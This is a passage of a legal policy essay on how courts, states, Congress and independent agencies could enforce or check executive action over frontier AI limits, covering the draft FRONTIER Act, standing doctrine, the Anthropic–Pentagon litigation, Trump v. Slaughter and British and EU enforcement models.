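The TikTok case gives little reason to rely on that second possibility. In 2024 Congress barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok while a Chinese company controlled it, and made the US Attorney General the only enforcer. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump then repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and the Attorney General assured companies that they faced no liability. The law went unenforced until a deal over TikTok's American business closed in January 2026, and no court intervened. A president could treat a limit on frontier AI the same way.

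In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), an environmental group sued because off-road vehicles were damaging land that the Bureau of Land Management had to keep suitable for preservation as wilderness. That duty was binding but vague. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute on challenging federal agencies, lets a judge compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this power covers only specific steps that the law requires. If the law sets a deadline for a decision, a judge can make the agency decide, but can't tell it what to decide.

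Even when a statute says that officials "shall" act, a plaintiff may lack standing to make them do so. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), a statute said that immigration officers "shall" arrest certain people, and two states challenged guidelines on whom the officers should arrest first. The states had spent money on prisons and public services because of the guidelines, but eight justices agreed that they lacked standing. Five of those justices reasoned that people ordinarily have no legal interest in whether the government arrests or prosecutes someone else. They added that the answer might differ if Congress expressly let a defined group of injured claimants sue over weak enforcement.

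### The exception that Massachusetts won

In 1999 environmental groups petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The EPA refused, and Massachusetts and other states sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4 in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Massachusetts had standing because rising seas were taking coastal land it owned. The Clean Air Act also gave it a right to challenge the refusal, and the majority thought a state deserved "special solicitude" when it invoked such a right.

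The Court distinguished a refusal to write a rule from a refusal to pursue a violator. Agencies refuse petitions for rules less often than they decline to pursue violators, usually do so on legal grounds, and must explain the refusal publicly. A judge can therefore check whether the statute allows those reasons. The EPA had relied partly on the president's preference for other policies, a reason the Clean Air Act did not allow.

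A state could try the same thing against a passive Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary for AI Security to follow the ordinary federal rulemaking procedure, which lets any interested person petition for a rule. California could petition for one requiring developers to make the corrections their verifiers recommend. If the Under Secretary refused, the state could challenge her reasons, provided it had suffered an injury comparable to the lost coastline, such as an AI agent's attack on its own computers.

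This route is slow. The EPA did not formally find that greenhouse gases endanger public health until December 2009, ten years after the petition. The route may also be narrowing. In *United States v. Texas*, the majority distinguished *Massachusetts v. EPA* as a case about rulemaking and did not rely on the "special solicitude" that case had given states on standing. Three other justices wondered whether that idea survived.

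### Duties and powers in the FRONTIER Act

These cases show fairly clearly that courts will make the executive perform a duty that has a trigger and a deadline, but will rarely make it use a power. The table applies this distinction to the July draft of the U.S. House bill, assuming that the claimant has standing.

| What the official would do | Trigger or deadline | Could a judge compel it? |
|---|---|---|
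| Write minimum rules for safety frameworks | 180 days after enactment | Yes, but the judge could not choose the rules |
| Write rules for states that want to opt in | None, since she "may" write them | No |
| Halt a dangerous model | None, since the Secretary "may" do so | No |
| Act on a verifier's warning of imminent catastrophe | The verifier has 72 hours to send it, but the Secretary has no deadline to respond | Probably not |
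| Answer a developer's request to lift an order | 14 days | Yes |
| Lift an order once the danger has passed | A trigger but no deadline | Probably |

The duties that protect developers are much firmer than those that protect the public, and standing widens the gap. Tarn could obviously sue if the Secretary ignored its request to lift an order. If the Under Secretary missed her deadline for licensing verifiers, the nurse in Fresno would have no standing, and the best claimant would be a company that wanted a licence, because it couldn't sell its services until the rules existed.

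The most serious gap concerns the Secretary's response to a verifier's warning. Congress could require the Secretary, within five days of receiving one, either to halt the model or to publish reasons for refusing. As *United States v. Texas* suggested, Congress could also name the states and companies that may sue if a refusal harms them. A judge could then enforce the deadline and examine the reasons, although the Secretary could still refuse to halt the model.

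A stronger version would halt the model automatically when the verifier sent its warning, unless the Secretary cancelled the halt in writing. If the Secretary did nothing, the model would stay off the market. But the verifier, a private company, could then halt a model from its own client or a competitor's biggest customer just by sending a warning, and developers would argue that the Constitution doesn't allow Congress to give a private body that power. The five-day duty seems safer.

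### An emergency order, day by day

Now suppose the Secretary does halt Tarn's model, on a preliminary view that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary normally has to give Tarn notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too imminent to wait. In the table, Tarn asks for a hearing on the last possible day and everyone else uses all the time allowed.

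| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Last day to send the order to the congressional committees |
| 10 | Tarn's last day to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary's last day to hold the hearing and decide |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 55 | If Tarn sues on day 45, the court's last day to set a schedule |
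| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

Tarn can shorten this by applying sooner. If it applies on day 1, the Secretary must decide by day 31, and the provisional order lapses within seven days of that decision. If Tarn doesn't apply, the Secretary can issue a final order from day 11, which would get Tarn into court earlier but without a hearing.

Under the bill, courts ordinarily can't review a provisional order until there is a final one. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, ordinary review never becomes available. Tarn could lose 45 days, or three-quarters of its two-month lead, without a judge ever considering whether the danger was real. The Secretary could repeat the order only if the facts were materially different, but they might be for Tarn's next model.

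There is good reason for some delay before judicial review, because a developer's lawyers could ask a judge for relief within hours, and the judge might release a dangerous model before anyone had properly explained the danger. But that doesn't justify permanently protecting a lapsed order from review. Congress could let Tarn sue once the Secretary had issued a decision after the hearing or the order had lapsed, whichever came first.

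The bill's exception for constitutional claims covers claims that the emergency section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority, is unconstitutional. If Tarn claims that the Secretary used a valid power to punish its founder for a political donation, the exception may not apply, because that complaint is about how the Secretary used the power. Tarn would cite *Webster v. Doe* (1988), in which the Supreme Court said that Congress must speak clearly if it wants to bar courts from hearing constitutional claims. The bill could avoid this dispute by expressly covering claims about how the Secretary uses a power.

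Only the federal trial court in Washington can review a final order, and its decision can be appealed to the D.C. Circuit. Filing a suit doesn't suspend the order. The judge would defer to the Secretary on how dangerous the model was, but probably not on what "impending" means in the bill's definition of imminent risk. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended judges' deference to agencies' interpretations of law (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*).

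Tarn can't ignore a final order and contest it later. In a suit to enforce the order, the judge may not re-examine whether it is valid, and must order compliance even without proof of the irreparable harm that an injunction usually requires.

### Could anyone except the developer object?

Only the developer may ask for a hearing or apply to have an order lifted. But the bill doesn't limit who may challenge a final order in court, and the APA lets people sue over agency decisions that adversely affect them. A hospital that relied on Tarn's model could show that the order had interrupted its work. But it would also have to persuade the judge that its interests were among those the statute protects, which is harder when the statute is meant to prevent catastrophes.

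A challenge to a refusal to issue an order is unlikely to succeed because of *Chaney*. A decision to lift an order is easier to challenge, because the Secretary has to publish reasons for it and judges have long reviewed an agency's decision to revoke a safety rule much as they review a decision to adopt one. The nurse would still lack an injury, but a company that the model had already attacked might have one if it could show that the attack was likely to resume.

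Because the emergency procedure is exclusive, a developer can also sue if an official uses any other means to restrict its model over imminent catastrophic risk. This protection depends on the official's reason, because an official who says that Tarn is unreliable, or that its model threatens the military's supply chain, is arguably using a different power for a different purpose.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

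The main test so far of whether courts will restrain the executive over AI began with a dispute over military use of Anthropic's Claude models. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, then designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

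Because of those statutes, Anthropic went to two courts. A 2018 act on supply-chain security lets a company that receives notice of its exclusion petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, as the legal publication Lawfare explains. Anthropic challenged the president's directive and the other designation in a federal trial court in California.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March and issued a preliminary injunction blocking the measures before her. The government appealed on 2 April, according to a brief by Industry Trade Associations (2026). Six days later, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. It accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But it gave more weight to the risk of judges managing the military's supply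 of AI during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Judge Lin gave her full decision on 27 August in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Hegseth's designation was arbitrary and violated the statute he relied on. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was meant to support. The day after the department finalized the designation, its under secretary told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

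Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his powers. Under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a president who oversteps a statute doesn't automatically violate the Constitution, and Anthropic hadn't sued under any particular procurement law. A legislature that wants to bind the president should therefore include a right to sue in the statute that sets the limit. The FRONTIER Act gives that right only to developers.

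The president was not a defendant either, but Judge Lin could stop the agencies from carrying out his directive. She relied on a 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped a president's seizure of steel mills through an order against his cabinet secretary. She found Anthropic entitled to an injunction as well as the cancellation of Hegseth's measures, because cancellation alone would not prevent the agencies from resuming the president's boycott. The government remained free to end its contracts lawfully.

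The D.C. Circuit then ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September. The statute at issue in the California case required a risk that "an adversary" would sabotage or subvert a product, while the 2018 act covers "any person" who might "manipulate" one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no quarrel" with the California ruling.

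Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that the act does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading seems to fit a list that begins with sabotage better than the majority's does. On the majority's reading, nearly every developer manipulates its model, since safety training consists largely of teaching it to refuse.

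On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. But in early December the full court declined to revisit a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations (Lotshaw, 2026, *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*).

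For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work, but other agencies can't enforce the president's boycott. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) observes that the government needed only one win to create risks for contractors. This matters to anyone drafting limits on the executive, because an official with several overlapping powers can choose the least restricted one. The FRONTIER Act's exclusive procedure would probably not have helped Anthropic, since the Pentagon never claimed that Claude was about to cause a catastrophe.

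Judge Lin acted encouragingly fast, issuing her injunction 27 days after the president's announcement. But if the government had used a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, she would have had no power to hear most of Anthropic's case 27 days into the order.

The American Civil Liberties Union and employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but only by filing briefs. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, there would have been no exclusion to challenge and no case to support. Americans worried about surveillance would have needed their own claim.

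### When the government breaks a limit itself

If the Pentagon trained its own frontier model and skipped a test that the law requires of private developers, the FRONTIER Act might not apply. The Act regulates entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and a military laboratory could argue that it doesn't do so. The bill also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A claimant might overcome that exclusion, but would first have to show that the project broke another law. California couldn't impose its own limits on the project, because states can't regulate federal agencies without Congress's consent.

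A claimant would then face **sovereign immunity**, the rule that nobody can sue the United States without its consent. In the APA, Congress consented to suits that ask a court to stop or correct unlawful agency action, but not to suits for money. The APA doesn't cover the president, or military authority exercised in the field in wartime. A suit over a training run in Virginia could therefore proceed more easily than one over a targeting system in use abroad.

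Victims seeking money can sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes the government liable for many careless acts but not for officials' policy choices. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby caught polio from a vaccine, and his family alleged that federal officials had licensed it without receiving test data that the rules required. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue because officials have no discretion to skip a mandatory step. For the same reason, a statute that requires a particular test would help victims of a government AI model much more than one that requires the Pentagon to take reasonable care.

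Fines against federal agencies require even clearer consent from Congress. In 1992 the Supreme Court stopped Ohio from fining the Energy Department for past pollution at a uranium plant, because Congress had not clearly agreed to such penalties. Congress amended the hazardous waste law later that year to allow them. Even if an AI statute leaves out fines, it should say expressly that it binds federal agencies and specify who may sue them.

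Secrecy may be the hardest obstacle. The state secrets privilege, which ended an engineer's suit over missile-defence tests, goes back to *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three widows wanted the accident report on an Air Force crash that had killed their husbands. The Supreme Court let the government withhold the report without showing it to the judge. The Air Force declassified the report decades later, and it described poor maintenance and no secret technology. For a classified AI project, Congress could require a judge to inspect the test record privately. But the Supreme Court might not accept such a rule in every case, since the executive argues that the privilege has roots in the Constitution.

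Most government AI is less secret. Caputo reports that federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, including 445 they classed as high-impact. If one of those systems wrongly stopped the nurse's disability payments, she would have an ordinary injury and could sue.

Even if the nurse won, the ruling might not protect anyone else. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), which arose from the president's order restricting birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal judges probably can't issue injunctions to protect people who aren't part of a case. A judge could restore the nurse's payments without stopping the agency from using the same system on everyone else.

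*CASA* matters less for the training or release of a model, because a judge can't stop a training run just for the nurse. The Court used the example of a neighbour who plays loud music. A judge can't have it turned down for one house only, so everyone on the street benefits. Where relief can be divided, claimants can try a class action on behalf of everyone affected or ask the judge to cancel the agency's decision under the APA, since *CASA* left both routes open.

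### Can states or Congress sue instead?

Even states and legislators need standing to sue an executive that breaks the law. The table shows whether they would likely have it if no AI statute gives them a special right to sue.

| Claimant | The executive ignores a violation | It wrongly halts a model | It breaks a limit itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Rarely, but it may contest a refusal to write a rule that would protect it | Yes, if its own agencies lose the model | Yes, if the breach damages its property or systems |
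| Individual member of Congress | No | No | No, except perhaps to obtain information |
| House or Senate | Probably not | Probably not | Perhaps, if the executive spent money that Congress had refused |

The Supreme Court held in 1923, and repeated in 2023, that a state can't sue the federal government simply to protect its residents. The state needs an injury of its own. California might argue that an order halting OpenAI's models would reduce the state's tax revenue, but the Court warned in *United States v. Texas* that indirect effects on a state's budget are a weak basis for standing. California would have a stronger claim if a state hospital had lost access to the models.

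Individual legislators almost always fail to establish standing. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), six members of Congress challenged a law that let the president cancel items of spending. The Supreme Court held that a general loss of legislative power did not injure them personally. Members may do better if a statute entitles them to a document. The D.C. Circuit allowed a suit of that kind in 2020, but the Supreme Court vacated the ruling after the members dropped their case. Under the FRONTIER Act, committees would receive emergency orders, but individual members would have no right to receive them.

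The House has had some success suing as a body over spending. In 2015 a federal judge let it challenge health-care spending that Congress had not approved, but not the administration's delay in enforcing the requirement that employers provide insurance. A Commerce Department decision to ignore Tarn would closely resemble that delay. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit let the House sue over money diverted to a border wall, though the Supreme Court set that decision aside after the dispute ended. If the Pentagon spent money on an untested model after Congress had forbidden it, the House could argue that it has standing, but it would have no settled precedent to rely on.

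Congress may do better to ask for evidence. In 2020 the full D.C. Circuit held that a House committee had standing to enforce a subpoena in court, and that reasoning could extend to a subpoena for the Secretary's file on Tarn. A committee would need a majority that wants the file, and the incoming Democratic majorities may well want it. But the executive can resist for a long time. The committee in the 2020 case sued in August 2019 for the testimony of Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, and didn't hear it until June 2021.

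## Can an enforcer be made independent of the executive?

Congress could once directly prevent a president from shielding a company such as Tarn by giving enforcement to an independent agency, whose heads the president could not dismiss at will. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended that option for nearly every federal agency that enforces the law. Britain and the European Union can still give enforcement to independent agencies.

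### The end of the protected commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer deception, was the model for American independent agencies. Congress gave it five commissioners with seven-year terms, no more than three of them from one party, and let the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, anyway. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC held none of the president's executive power because it filled in the details of laws, much like a legislature, and judged cases, much like a court. Congress went on to create dozens of agencies on the same plan.

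In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of any wrongdoing. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices sided with him and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, who needs officers to help enforce the law. Because voters hold the president responsible for what those officers do, Roberts argued, the president must be able to dismiss any he no longer trusts. Roberts allowed that agencies with no executive power might be treated differently, but he called the FTC "not a close case" because it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house and sues in federal court.

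An AI commission could hardly do its job without at least one of those powers. It would use the first to require a test for biological weapons risk, the second to fine Tarn for skipping the test, and the third to ask a judge to take the model off the market. Congress can still create such a commission, but it probably can't stop the president from firing members who vote to sue.

Protection against removal without cause could once delay a president's control of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission has five members, no more than three from one party, and one term ends each year, so a president who inherited three opponents might have waited almost two and a half years for a majority. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a Democratic member, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. *Slaughter* decided only the FTC's case, but the dissent lists the nuclear commission among the agencies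 the ruling is likely to transform.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, pointed out that the Constitution has no provision on dismissing officers. Presidents already influenced the commissions by choosing their chairs and shaping their budgets, and could dismiss a member who had neglected her duty. She argued that without protection from dismissal, the rules on party balance and long terms mean little, since a president can dismiss every member of the other party.

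Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the same concentration of power. He wrote that a company out of favour might escape one agency and then face a new rule from a second and a prosecution from a third. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives AI developers a fairly concrete reason to share that worry.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Court protected Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to dismiss her over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Court ruled 5–4 that he first had to give her notice and a chance to answer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The Court also upheld the rule that a president needs cause to dismiss a governor, although the government hadn't challenged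 it.

The majority relied on history, treating the Federal Reserve as a successor to the first two national banks. The First Congress created the first bank, whose directors answered to private shareholders, and the second had similar independence. The Congressional Research Service observes that future claims to independence may therefore depend on finding a counterpart from the founding era.

Frontier AI has no such counterpart, but advocates of an independent enforcer could argue from purpose instead. A president who wants an impressive product launch may ignore a danger that hasn't materialised, just as one who wants cheap credit before an election may ignore later inflation. Sotomayor asked why the principle should stop at monetary policy, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. The comparison is a good argument to make to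 Congress, but it would probably fail in court because the *Cook* majority relied on historical lineage.

### Would a cabinet department be any worse?

Before *Slaughter*, a cabinet department was plainly less independent than a commission. Now the president could dismiss the secretary of the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence about as easily as the members of a new AI commission. The main difference is that a secretary could decide alone whether to halt Tarn's model or ignore it, while a commission would need several members to agree.

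Congress can still use a commission's voting rules to slow a president down. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority. If an AI commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needed four votes to act, at least one member from the other party would have to agree before it could punish Tarn for its founder's political donations. The Senate could also refuse to confirm weak nominees.

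These rules protect Tarn from abuse, but they make it easier to neglect enforcement. A president who wanted no cases brought could dismiss members until the commission lacked a quorum. The National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and workers, spent most of 2025 unable to rule after Trump dismissed one of its members. A quorum rule is safer where a developer needs a licence before releasing a model, because a commission without a quorum can't grant one. If the commission instead pursues violations after release, the model stays on sale while the commission lacks a quorum.

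The ruling may also affect the people who do the testing. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, says it allows for arguments that the president can also dismiss lower-ranking officers and civil servants. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law scholar, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that she was struck by the ruling's breadth. If a department's biologist could lose her job for reporting that Tarn's model was dangerous, the secretary might never receive an honest report. Congress could require the department to publish its technical findings on a fixed date, which would at least make them harder to suppress.

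### Bodies that only decide cases

*Slaughter* left open some possibility of independence for a body that only judges cases. In 1948 Congress created the War Claims Commission to decide compensation claims by prisoners of war, internees and religious organisations. According to the Federalist Society's summary of the case, President Dwight Eisenhower replaced a member named Wiener, who sued for his salary. In *Wiener v. United States* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled for him unanimously, even though the statute didn't restrict dismissal. The Court inferred that Congress hadn't wanted claims decided by people who feared for their jobs.

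Roberts described that commission as solely adjudicatory and didn't expressly overrule *Wiener*. But he also called the FTC's in-house judging an executive power, and *Wiener* had relied on the reasoning of *Humphrey's Executor*. It is unclear how much of *Wiener* survives.

The legal case for independence is somewhat stronger for courts that Congress has created outside the ordinary judiciary. US Tax Court judges, for instance, serve 15-year terms rather than life terms, and the president can dismiss them only for cause. In 1991 the Supreme Court described the Tax Court as a court of law that exercises only judicial power. In *Slaughter*, the Court said that removal protection for such judges raises a "different set of questions", which it did not decide.

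An AI tribunal would have a better chance of staying independent of the president if Congress limited it to deciding cases. In December 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld Trump's dismissal of members of the labour board and of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals by federal employees, though both boards mainly decide cases. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, noted that the ruling might still leave room for limits on dismissing officers who act like judges. In The Regulatory Review's *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (2026), the law professor Samuel Estreicher, who filed a brief supporting Slaughter, proposes a tribunal that would write no rules and couldn't enforce its own orders. The president's appointees, or the party subject to an order, would take the order to court.

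Even civil service protections may not be enough to make an enforcer independent of the executive. The Merit Systems Protection Board, by then down to two Republican members, ruled that such protections for immigration judges interfered with the president's authority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Agency Judges' Job Protections Take Hit in Boost for Trump Power*. The judges have appealed.

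Even a fully protected tribunal could do nothing about Tarn's skipped test unless somebody had the right to bring it the case.

### Independence in the states

*Slaughter* concerns the president's power, and the US Constitution largely leaves states free to divide power among their own officials. Most states elect their attorney general, so the governor can't dismiss the person who enforces SB 53 or a law like it.

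A state could go further. California's governor appoints the five members of the Public Utilities Commission, but only the Legislature can remove them, by a two-thirds vote of each house, for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption. Members of an AI commission with the same protection could inspect, fine and sue Tarn without risking dismissal by the governor.

California's privacy agency has a weaker form of independence, because several officials share the power to appoint its board. The governor chooses two of the five members, and the attorney general and the leaders of the two legislative houses choose one each. Each official can dismiss their own appointees at will, but no single official can dismiss a majority. The agency has issued fines, including one of $1.35 million against the retailer Tractor Supply in 2025.

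A commission protected from the governor can still be influenced by industry. Emails published in 2014 showed that the utility PG&E had privately lobbied the Public Utilities Commission over which judge would hear a case on its gas rates. A state AI commission would also need rules against such private contact, and against staff leaving for jobs at the companies they had inspected.

For federal lawmakers, the more serious problem is that Congress can preempt a state's limits and so end the commission's enforcement of them. The state enforcer's independence therefore depends on federal law, but it is currently the most complete kind available in the United States, because one protected body can both investigate and bring the case.

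### Officers who answer to Congress or the courts

Congress might prefer an enforcer that answers to it. *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) concerned a law that required the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to work out spending cuts that the president then had to carry out. Congress could remove the Comptroller General by passing a resolution for any of several listed causes. The Supreme Court held 7–2 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the law.

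Congress can still have an independent investigator. *Slaughter* says that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, and treats gathering information as one of those functions. An AI auditor answering to Congress could check every six months whether the Commerce Department had acted on verifiers' warnings, and disclose that Tarn's file had sat unopened since March. It couldn't fine or sue Tarn, but its report might embarrass the Secretary or help a state bring its own case.

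A court-appointed prosecutor could bring the case. After Watergate, Congress let a panel of three judges appoint an **independent counsel** to investigate senior officials. Only the US Attorney General could dismiss the counsel, and only for good cause. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement 7–1 in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). It held that the counsel was an "inferior officer", meaning one with limited duties and a superior, and that the president kept enough control over her.

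*Slaughter* didn't overrule *Morrison*, but Roberts quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's lone dissent from it and said nothing to reassure its supporters. The Trump administration argues that Congress may protect only inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking role from removal, according to Lawfare's account of another dismissal case. A counsel appointed to find out whether Tarn skipped one test might fit that description, but a permanent AI prosecutor probably wouldn't, because choosing which developers to prosecute would mean making policy.

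Under the old law, judges could appoint a counsel only if the US Attorney General asked for one, and no court could review a refusal. An AI version with the same rule would fail in the cases of neglect it was meant to solve. Removing the rule would leave the president with less control than the Court accepted in *Morrison*. A prosecutor with a single target and no other cases also has little reason to stop investigating. Congress let the law lapse in 1999, after an investigation of President Bill Clinton's land deals had turned into one about an affair.

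Having judges appoint an enforcer does little to make the enforcer independent if the executive can still dismiss them. In July 2025 federal judges in New Jersey chose Desiree Grace to run the local federal prosecutor's office, and the US Attorney General announced her removal the same day.

Courts have a stronger position when someone defies their orders. In *Young v. United States ex rel. Vuitton* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a judge can appoint a lawyer to prosecute criminal contempt of court if the government declines to do so. If Tarn refused a judge's order to run the test, the judge could appoint a prosecutor in this way. But someone with standing would first have to win that order, and the president could still pardon anyone convicted.

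### Private inspectors

A president can't dismiss the staff of a licensed private verifier, but someone still has to act on its report. The Supreme Court has long let private bodies advise agencies and help carry out their programmes, provided a government body keeps the final say. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit applied that principle to FINRA, a private regulator of stockbrokers. It held 2–1 that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission reviewed the decision.

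A verifier that could order Tarn's model off the market would face the same objection. If a federal official had to approve the order, the president could control the outcome by controlling the official. A verifier chosen by Tarn might be less independent of Tarn than of the White House. It makes sense to use private inspectors to find out what happened, and to send their findings to several governments so that no single official can suppress them.

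### A British watchdog that can sue the government

Before Britain left the European Union, the European Commission could take its government to court over environmental breaches. Parliament created the Office for Environmental Protection (OEP) to partly replace that oversight in England and Northern Ireland. The OEP's main purpose is to make public authorities obey environmental law. Anyone can complain to it free of charge, without having to show an injury.

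The OEP investigates failures that it considers serious. It can send an authority an information notice, which requires a reply, and then a decision notice, which sets out the breach and the steps to correct it. The OEP can't fine anyone, but it can ask the High Court for an environmental review if the authority refuses to comply. If the judge declares that the authority broke the law, the authority must publish a response within two months. The judge can also order the authority to act, but ordinarily not if that would cause substantial hardship to others. In urgent cases the OEP can skip the notices and seek ordinary judicial review.

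The OEP's best-known case, opened in June 2022, investigated why water companies discharged so much untreated sewage into English rivers. In December 2024 it found that the environment department, the Environment Agency and the water regulator Ofwat had all failed to comply with the law. Ofwat had failed in its duty to make enforcement orders against water companies, and the nurse would make a similar complaint about an attorney general who ignored Tarn. The OEP acknowledged that all three bodies were already correcting their approach.

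By the end of 2024, three years after it gained its powers, the OEP had not brought an environmental review of its own. It had joined other people's cases, including one in which the Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that a council had to consider the emissions from burning the oil before approving new wells. Northern Ireland published an overdue environmental plan in 2024 after the OEP opened an investigation. The threat of court may be helping to secure compliance, or the OEP may be too cautious, and three years of results aren't enough to tell which.

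An AI version would have to work much faster, since the sewage investigation took 30 months and Tarn's lead lasts two months. It would also need a different rule on hardship, because Tarn could argue that halting its model would hurt thousands of customers. The OEP's independence also has limits. The environment secretary appoints its chair, his department funds it, and he can issue guidance on its enforcement policy. However, he can dismiss its non-executive members only on listed grounds.

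Congress couldn't copy the OEP at the federal level. An officer who sues for the United States exercises executive power, so after *Slaughter* the president could dismiss her for suing the Commerce Department.

### Complete independence in the European Union

European Union law requires member states' data protection authorities, which enforce rules on personal information, to "act with complete independence". An authority's members may not take instructions from anybody, and a government can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or because they no longer meet the conditions for the job. Governments must also give the authority enough money and let it choose its own staff.

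The EU's Court of Justice has enforced the independence requirement strictly. In 2010 it ruled against Germany, whose regional governments supervised the authorities responsible for private companies. The Commission didn't have to prove that a government had interfered, because the risk of political influence was enough. In 2012 the Court ruled against Austria, where the federal chancellery supervised the official who managed the authority's daily work.

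At the end of 2011, Hungary removed its commissioner by abolishing his office and creating a new authority under someone else. The Court held that this broke EU law because he had a right to finish his six-year term, but it ruled in April 2014, when only about five months of the term remained. *Cook* offers better protection against such delay, since American judges can keep a Federal Reserve governor in office while the case continues.

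In March 2023, Italy's independent data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month while it made changes. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate, but he had no power to cancel it. An American cabinet secretary who issued a similar order could expect pressure from the White House. Supporters of the Italian order would cite it as evidence that independence works, while Salvini's supporters would object that an unelected body had deprived millions of people of a useful product.

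Regulators that are independent of ministers still face complaints that they are too close to industry. In 2025 Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters, appointed a former Meta lobbyist as one of its three data protection commissioners.

### Should voters be able to dismiss the enforcer?

The *Slaughter* majority makes a serious democratic argument that if the president controls enforcement, people "know whom to blame—and whom to fire". If a protected commission wrongly halts Tarn's model, or fails to halt a dangerous one, voters can't dismiss its members, and the president can say it wasn't his decision. Roberts added that commissions free of the president tend to come under Congress's influence instead, so they don't escape politics.

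Elections work best as a check on decisions that voters can see. If a president openly let companies release dangerous models, millions of people would notice and could vote against his party. But they would probably never learn that one official had ignored a missing test. Even if they did, they would also be voting on taxes, wars and everything else, and a president in his second term can't run again. The prospect of an election therefore gives an official little reason to open Tarn's file.

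Germany made much the same argument as Roberts, and the Court of Justice answered that democracy doesn't require ministers to control every public body. A parliament can write the law that an authority applies, appoint its leaders and demand regular reports, and courts can review the authority's decisions. Elected politicians then remain responsible for the rules but can't choose who is exempt from enforcement.

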